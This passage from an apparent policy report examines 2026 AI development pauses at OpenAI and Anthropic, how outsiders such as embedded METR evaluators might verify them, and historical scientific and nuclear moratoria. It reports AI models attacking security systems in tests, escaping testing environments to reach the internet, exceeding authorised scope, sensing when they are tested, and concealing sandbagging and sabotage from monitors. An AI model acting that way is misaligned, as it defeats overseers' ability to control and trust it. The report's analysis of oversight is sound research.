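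The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more in the long run than its pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could run those models only about 83% (1/1.2) as much, which is equivalent to losing about 61 days a year. This overhead varies a lot between types of work, and OpenAI can buy more chips, but the overhead will continue for as long as the monitoring does.

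Training also changed. OpenAI says it now uses its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, trains models to be more honest about what they have done, and tries harder to stop them exploiting weaknesses in how it scores them. Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and its pretraining data. Before adopting a significant new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

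### Whether models behaved better

The most direct evidence comes from the long-running model. After rebuilding its safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The rebuilt safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI also found that the model had been forgetting instructions during long tasks, and that training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

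This is a sensible test because it compares the same model before and after the changes. But OpenAI published no percentages, chose the situations itself, and acknowledged that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same thing each time. The test also mainly measured how well the monitors caught bad behaviour rather than how often the model attempted it.

Astra's results are more impressive. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with very hard hacking tasks and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked those systems in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, against 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour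 in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

These improvements can't be credited to the pauses, however. OpenAI attributes them to several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed how it pretrained the model, and that work must have begun well before July. The pauses may have given staff time to make some final improvements, but OpenAI would have to publish results for Astra from before and after its summer changes to measure that.

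A perfect score also doesn't rule out misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 100 clean tests are compatible with misbehaviour in about 3% of tasks. The calculation assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as in real use, but outside testers found that Astra could often tell when it was being tested.

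Astra also became harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance in tests and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it found this mainly by asking the model to misbehave. But the company's new safeguards rely heavily on reading what models write, and that method became less reliable while OpenAI was expanding its use.

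Later events suggest that any improvement was incomplete. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, so its defences worked better than they had in July. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, something OpenAI had praised Astra for doing. The company found the problem in testing before release, but whatever had improved Astra's behaviour evidently hadn't carried over fully to its successor.

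Anthropic has published no comparable measurements from its six-week delay, which was still under way at the end of November. The model it plans to start training in January will be the first test of whether the revised training data and environments made a difference.

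## Can outsiders tell whether a developer is holding back?

Outsiders can't yet confirm most of the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. That has begun to change at Anthropic, where an independent team now has nearly the same access as an employee. Securities law and state AI laws penalise some false statements about safety, but they don't require a developer to keep holding a model back.

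### What it takes to confirm a pause

To confirm a pause, an outsider first needs the developer's original plan, because a delay is measured against what the company would otherwise have done. If nobody outside saw the schedule beforehand, the company can call any start date late. A developer could solve this by giving its training schedule to an independent evaluator in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it.

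An outsider also needs to know which activity stopped and how much computing power the developer used in the meantime. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay, but a project that is small for a frontier developer can be large by other standards. If a hypothetical developer ran 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half speed for six weeks, the chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the smaller projects used only a tenth of that, they would still use more than four times the computing power that went into DeepSeek's R1.

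Outsiders also need to know why a developer resumed work after a pause. If the developer published a standard for resuming beforehand, others can ask for evidence that it met the standard. Otherwise, they can't tell whether it finished its safety work or decided not to wait any longer.

For Anthropic's delay to pretraining its next model, little of this information is public:

| What an outsider needs | What Anthropic has made public | What rests on its word |
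|---|---|---|
| The original plan | A recent decision to delay by more than a month, disclosed on 26 October | That training would have started in November |
| The activity stopped | Pretraining of one new frontier model | That this training hasn't begun |
| Computing power used meanwhile | That smaller research projects continue | How much they use, and what the other chips are doing |
| The reason for resuming | The aims of better security and alignment | What counts as good enough, and whether Anthropic has achieved it |

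Even the public facts are hard to reconcile. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect its model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In November, Amodei also cited alignment. In October, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described the pause as if it had already lasted more than a month, but Amodei's delay runs from November to January. Most likely, Anthropic had decided by October on a delay that hadn't yet begun. Tech Trenches treats the two as the same delay, but only someone with access to Anthropic's plans could confirm that they are.

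### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. He wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the evaluators would follow the decisions behind each model and look for the company's blind spots.

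On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had started this work. They have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

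The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

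None of these exclusions should prevent METR from confirming a pause, since an evaluator can see whether a model's training has begun without knowing its architecture. An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows that evaluators can get such information. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, staff numbers and the computing power used for training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

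METR also learned about three unreleased models and when their training runs had ended. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates as July, August to September, and September to October. The last date fits the suspicion that Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway, but confirming this would require knowing what the company had planned for November. METR's project ended before then, so METR couldn't tell whether the next run would have started that month. The six embedded evaluators are in a much better position to find out.

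### Who pays and who may publish

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning that they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR largely meets that condition. It relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months.

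Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is different because Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

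Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for access. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts worry that this could weaken the reviewers' independence. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might not be invited back.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier. The middle tier gives evaluators more information, and the top tier, which only METR occupies, adds access similar to an employee's. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require them to redact information in certain narrow categories. They may then tell the public whether they think the redactions were justified.

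METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help other developers go faster too (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

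McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for a pause. METR could confirm that a training run hadn't started, or that computing use had stayed below an agreed limit, without helping a rival train a better model.

Anthropic has adopted embedded evaluators more visibly than OpenAI has. Altman promised in September to accept them, but Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA reported that Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. METR's published work on OpenAI that autumn came from short projects, such as a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, rather than from a permanent team. OpenAI may have other arrangements that it hasn't announced.

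### After an adverse finding

METR has already published findings that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. METR's criticism didn't show that the models were dangerous, since Anthropic's conclusion could still be right.

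In November, METR reviewed the next report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could compare the public version of that report with a private one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a factor of 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible but misleading, and nobody without access to the private version could have known that.

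METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The evaluators' arrangement doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything after such a finding. Anthropic's scaling policy can require a delay for models that dramatically accelerate research, but only if Anthropic itself judges that it also has clear evidence about its competitors. McCandlish responded to METR by promising a report on where the company stood against its policy.

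Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period less than four weeks after METR published its findings, which may have influenced that decision. The findings are less likely to explain the delay to pretraining, because Anthropic had disclosed that delay ten days before METR published them.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work on site to spot trouble before it harms the public.

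One problem is scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. This is a serious objection to relying on six evaluators to find every problem, but checking whether one large training run has started is a much smaller job.

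The more important difference is that bank regulators have more power than METR. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and American regulators can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation and can't give it orders. If METR discovered that Anthropic had secretly resumed training, it could tell the public but couldn't stop the run.

Information can change what a company does if others act on it. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about dangerous incidents involving AI agents. A rival that would pause only if Anthropic did could rely on METR to confirm that Anthropic had paused. METR's right to publish also gives it an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are usually confidential. But a company that expects to gain enough by racing may accept the bad publicity.

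A regulator that has enough power may still not use it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had spotted weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An AI regulator would need to be willing to use its powers, especially against companies that the government regards as important to beating China.

### An industry-wide promise about auditing

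Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They include Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports.

The voluntary accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it faces only criticism. Outsiders can easily check whether a signatory has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to learn what the auditor can see. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company might satisfy it with even a narrow review that the auditor can publish only with the company's permission.

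Auditors also need standards to audit against, and Anthropic acknowledges that none yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for government-licensed private bodies that would develop methods of overseeing AI. Without common standards, each signatory could keep its promise in its own way, and nobody could usefully compare the results.

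### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic first disclosed its training delay in a document that carries legal liability. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. If the statement contains a false or misleading claim that would matter to investors, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

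Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, also read the document before the sale. They may ask a company to substantiate its claims, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. They had nearly five months with Anthropic's confidential drafts before the company published its filing on 26 October, but they may not have checked the training schedule.

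The filing is good evidence that Anthropic postponed something, but weaker evidence that the delay was a serious sacrifice, because the disclosure appears among about 94 pages of risks. Companies write such pages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have more to fear from omitting a risk than from exaggerating one.

Having to inform investors also brought out facts the public hadn't seen. NDTV reports that the filing described four AI models that had escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some of its hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, which helps explain the summer pause it had disclosed in August.

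However, securities law doesn't bind Anthropic to the delay. Anthropic told investors about a decision it had made, and that statement would still have been true if the company later changed its mind. The law also compensates shareholders who lose money, rather than members of the public whom a model endangers.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic committed itself in the same filing to embedded evaluators but treated the rest of pacing as a matter for the whole industry. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Its founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them to end a delay or extend one.

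### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give some safety policies legal force more directly, by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Under SB 53, the state can punish a developer for breaking a promise in its legally required framework. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have paused a dangerous model might therefore break the law even if it had never been obliged to pause.

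The developer writes the framework and can leave out whatever it doesn't want to be bound by. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance document, because the company designed the document to be easy to follow. If Anthropic added its six-week delay or its 14-day waiting period to that document, it would have to comply until it amended the text. While these measures remain voluntary, Anthropic can end them at any time.

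SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This prevents a company from changing its rules in secret, but the company can still raise its danger thresholds or reduce the required safeguards just as a model approaches those thresholds.

Gallagher also objects that neither law provides for independent verification and that the fines are too small. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which means it took in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, about every eight minutes. Embarrassment and investor lawsuits may deter it more than the fine would.

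According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball defends SB 53's flexibility by arguing that the technology changes too fast for politicians to specify good safety methods. That is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring a company to let outsiders check whether it did what it promised.

The laws could also change. Tech Trenches reports that in October Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, although the company said after a leak that it would revise that part.

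### Employees who report breaches

An employee may learn that a pause is a sham long before an evaluator does. A large training run takes many people and chips, so a company would struggle to hide one from its own staff. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would make it easier for employees to raise concerns without going to the press.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But these protections may not cover someone who reports a broken voluntary pause. Suppose an Anthropic engineer saw the training run planned for January begin secretly in December. The engineer might not have one of the protected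 jobs, and starting early wouldn't by itself break the law.

The engineer would have a stronger case if Anthropic had lied to investors about the delay. The SEC protects people who report securities fraud and can pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Employees who expose a false statement therefore have better legal protection than those who report a broken promise.

Employees also have financial reasons to keep quiet, since many own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped these terms after they became public. Whistleblowers are a useful safeguard, but employees' silence doesn't show that a company is keeping its word.

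### The trust that remains

Embedded evaluators let the public rely partly on METR instead of the developer, which is an improvement because METR doesn't profit from faster training. But a determined company could still mislead evaluators. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and it acknowledges that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Employee-like access lets METR check more such answers against internal records, though six people can check only some of them.

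The prospectus and the state laws make it riskier for a company to lie about what it has done. The public still has to trust the company to choose a demanding standard and keep holding back when that becomes expensive. If Anthropic begins its next training run in January, METR may be able to confirm the date and report on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, but Anthropic alone will decide whether they are good enough.

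## Earlier moratoria in science and weapons testing

Scientists and governments have voluntarily stopped dangerous work several times. Geneticists paused some of their experiments in 1974, and flu researchers did the same in 2012. No one is known to have broken either pause. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed. In 2018, one scientist broke an international norm against altering the genes of future children. In all four cases, the participants had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

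### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, to genes from a bacterium. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA could get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he paused further work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

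By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974, Paul Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the request covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

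Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the moratorium was "universally observed". He led the effort and nobody inspected the laboratories, so his claim means only that no breach became public. That is still a good record for a request with no penalties. It probably helped that scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, which would have exposed anyone who broke the moratorium.

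The pause also had a clear end point, a meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules, which ended a moratorium of about seven months.

Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work. He also says the scientists wanted the research to go ahead and didn't want other people to write the rules. Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture suspect them of the same motive, though the scientists at Asilomar had this motive and were still genuinely cautious.

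The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to two kinds of protection:

- **Physical containment** ran from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.
- **Biological containment** ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 added tests in animals to confirm this.

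The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA work much like a threshold commitment, since more dangerous experiments need stronger safeguards. The main difference is that NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withdraw the money. Congress considered several laws on recombinant DNA but passed none, so the National Library of Medicine calls the result self-regulation. But scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing the funding that kept their laboratories open.

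Companies didn't depend on NIH money, so they could choose whether to follow the guidelines. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. The following year it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with other teams to copy the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. This is only one incident, but it suggests that the rules became harder to uphold once the research had commercial value.

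NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as evidence accumulated that the danger was minimal. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop when they are worried, but it provides little evidence about whether stopping prevents disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent.

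### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two did. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower was furious about the timing. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, recounts that Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and made it larger, in case he decided to stop afterwards.

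In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out whether violations of a nuclear test ban could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring stations could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain would too. This conditional offer worked, and all three countries had stopped testing by early November.

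All three countries rushed to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first three days of November, after the moratorium was supposed to begin. Eisenhower overlooked the late tests because he hoped the Soviets would then stop, which they did. Askell and colleagues' argument for forgiveness fits this case well. The rush also shows a drawback of announcing a pause in advance, since AI developers could likewise start their training runs early.

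Eisenhower extended the moratorium by two months in 1959, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. When the extension expired at the end of the year, he said the United States was free to test but would continue to hold back. The Soviet Union had already promised not to test as long as the Western powers didn't. For the next 20 months, each side held back only because it expected the other to do the same, as in an assurance game. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

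Meanwhile, the three governments were trying to negotiate a permanent ban. American tests from October 1958 seemed to show that monitors could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five. The United States therefore demanded more inspections on Soviet territory. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says that the new estimate turned out to be wrong, but by then it had badly damaged the talks.

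The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the number of inspections a year. By the end of 1962 the Americans thought eight to ten would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that the Soviets had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver. AI developers have a similar reason to limit what evaluators can see.

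During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos continued to run experiments in which a weapon's nuclear material released little or no energy. McDonnell thinks that extremely small tests of this kind at least violated the spirit of the moratorium. But they had a safety purpose. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, by Thorn and Westervelt, reports that they revealed weapons that might not be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers couldn't make some of the necessary design changes until full testing resumed. This is a precedent for Belrose's worry that a pause can hold up safety work, though the work here concerned accidents with existing weapons rather than the danger of nuclear war.

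The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. Generals had been pressing both Khrushchev and Kennedy to resume. The United States began underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. The British were more reluctant. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from Britain's military or its atomic scientists.

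According to Burr and Montford, the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Nearly all of them must have been tested in the 16 months after the moratorium collapsed, or about 13 a month. The three nuclear powers had averaged about three atmospheric tests a month between 1953 and 1958. The later figure includes underground tests, so the comparison is rough, but the increase looks a lot like the overhang that critics of an AI pause predict. The Soviet series was too large to organise in a few days, so the Soviets must have been preparing it while still observing the moratorium.

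In August 1963, the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which other countries could detect without sending inspectors. It allowed underground tests, which had caused most of the arguments about cheating. Neither France nor China signed. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which greatly benefited public health. But Burr and Montford argue that it also helped both sides develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

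The binding treaty therefore covered less than the voluntary moratorium had. But the moratorium bought time for negotiations, and the treaty lasted much longer.

### The pause in bird flu research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared the virus could escape from a laboratory or that terrorists could copy the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in research that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals.

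The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted 369 days. In February 2012, a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended that it continue until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety conditions for the research. The researchers agreed. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to make a decision. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013 because its aims had "been met in some countries" and were nearly met in others.

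This was a weaker condition than WHO's original one, and the people who applied it wanted to resume the work. They had a reason to hurry, since H5N1 was still evolving in nature and could have gained the ability to spread between mammals outside the laboratory. But one of the pause's stated purposes had been to explain the benefits of the research to the public, which had nothing to do with making it safer.

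The biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end the H5N1 research moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits (CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an assessment was still missing, but said the year had produced better explanations of safety precautions and more scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Journals published both papers in full during the pause, so it didn't keep the original results secret.

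Funders had more power to decide when work resumed. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (2013), Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues said that nobody should restart work in the United States, or with American funding abroad, until the US government had decided on its conditions. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks on the work that NIH didn't fund, while Kawaoka had to wait.

The American government later went much further. In 2014 it paused funding for research of this kind on flu and two other viruses, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review system (Reason, 2025). Since July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has prohibited federal funding for research that makes dangerous organisms more harmful. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose access to federal life science funding for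 up to five years. The policy doesn't prohibit privately funded research, which would require a new law, but it states that institutions that ignore the policy may find it harder to get federal money later.

### The norm against editing future children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool developed in 2012, made this much easier. In 2015, a group that included Berg and another signatory of the 1974 letter, David Baltimore, urged scientists not to use CRISPR to make babies. An international summit that December concluded that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus. Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory.

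The summit didn't say who would decide when these conditions were met, and nobody signed anything. In 2017, the US National Academies said in a report that trials might one day be acceptable for compelling medical reasons and under strict oversight. Chinese guidelines already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but had no clear penalties.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father had the virus. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by much safer means, and the edits didn't exactly reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third edited child was born later.

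Several American scientists knew about He's plans, and some had advised him against them, but none of them alerted the public. The story came out when a journalist found records of the trial in a Chinese registry. This is a discouraging precedent for relying on insiders to report a breach, although they had no formal duty to report it and no obvious authority to tell.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. In 2021, China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. Berg was also among 18 scientists and ethicists who in 2019 called for a more formal moratorium, with countries pledging not to permit heritable editing for a fixed period. Governments never agreed on such a pledge. An international summit in 2023 again concluded that heritable editing was unacceptable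 for the time being.

The norm failed to stop the first scientist determined to break it, but it may have discouraged others. No other scientist has publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited child. He Jiankui's imprisonment probably helped, as did the almost universal condemnation of his work, which made it clear that repeating it would not earn a scientist recognition.

In 2004, Berg predicted that another Asilomar would fail on this subject because of economic interests and irreconcilable ethical disagreements. The failure in 2018 was simpler, because nearly everyone agreed that He Jiankui shouldn't have edited the embryos, but nobody was in a position to stop him. Economic interests have begun to appear since then. In 2025, several American start-ups said they would research embryo editing, so some people may soon be able to profit from breaking the norm.

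### Fission papers and mirror bacteria

Physicists tried to withhold dangerous results before the Second World War. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish anything that could help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in the spring of 1939 it published evidence that fission releases several neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. American physicists then published their results too.

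A second attempt in 1940 went better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed American papers on fission, and journals voluntarily delayed the sensitive ones. By then the war had begun, and the government soon imposed secrecy on the whole field. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI developer that stops publishing information about one of its models could give its rivals a similar clue.

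The newest call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria's mirror-image molecules, which could lead to lethal infections in people, animals and plants. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Several of them had previously considered mirror organisms a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

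Conditions were close to ideal for a voluntary stop to work on mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists estimated that nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade. They also had little to give up, because chemists could probably make the useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without any living mirror organism (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026).

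No binding global rule yet prohibits making mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the American policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for making them, but much privately funded work is outside the funding restrictions. Scientists and officials discussed further steps in Singapore at the end of September. Scientists also disagree about which steps toward a mirror organism to avoid. Some would stop short of making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, while others worry about blocking useful research.

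A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, says some scientists may still try to create mirror life because they reject the warnings or think they can control the organism. The Carnegie Endowment sees voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a way to prepare for stronger government action. Scientists have followed the call for restraint so far, but it hasn't had a real test because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium.

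### What the six cases have in common

The table compares these cases with the AI pauses of 2026:

| Case | Number of actors | Commercial stakes | Visibility of a breach | Defined end point | Outside sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
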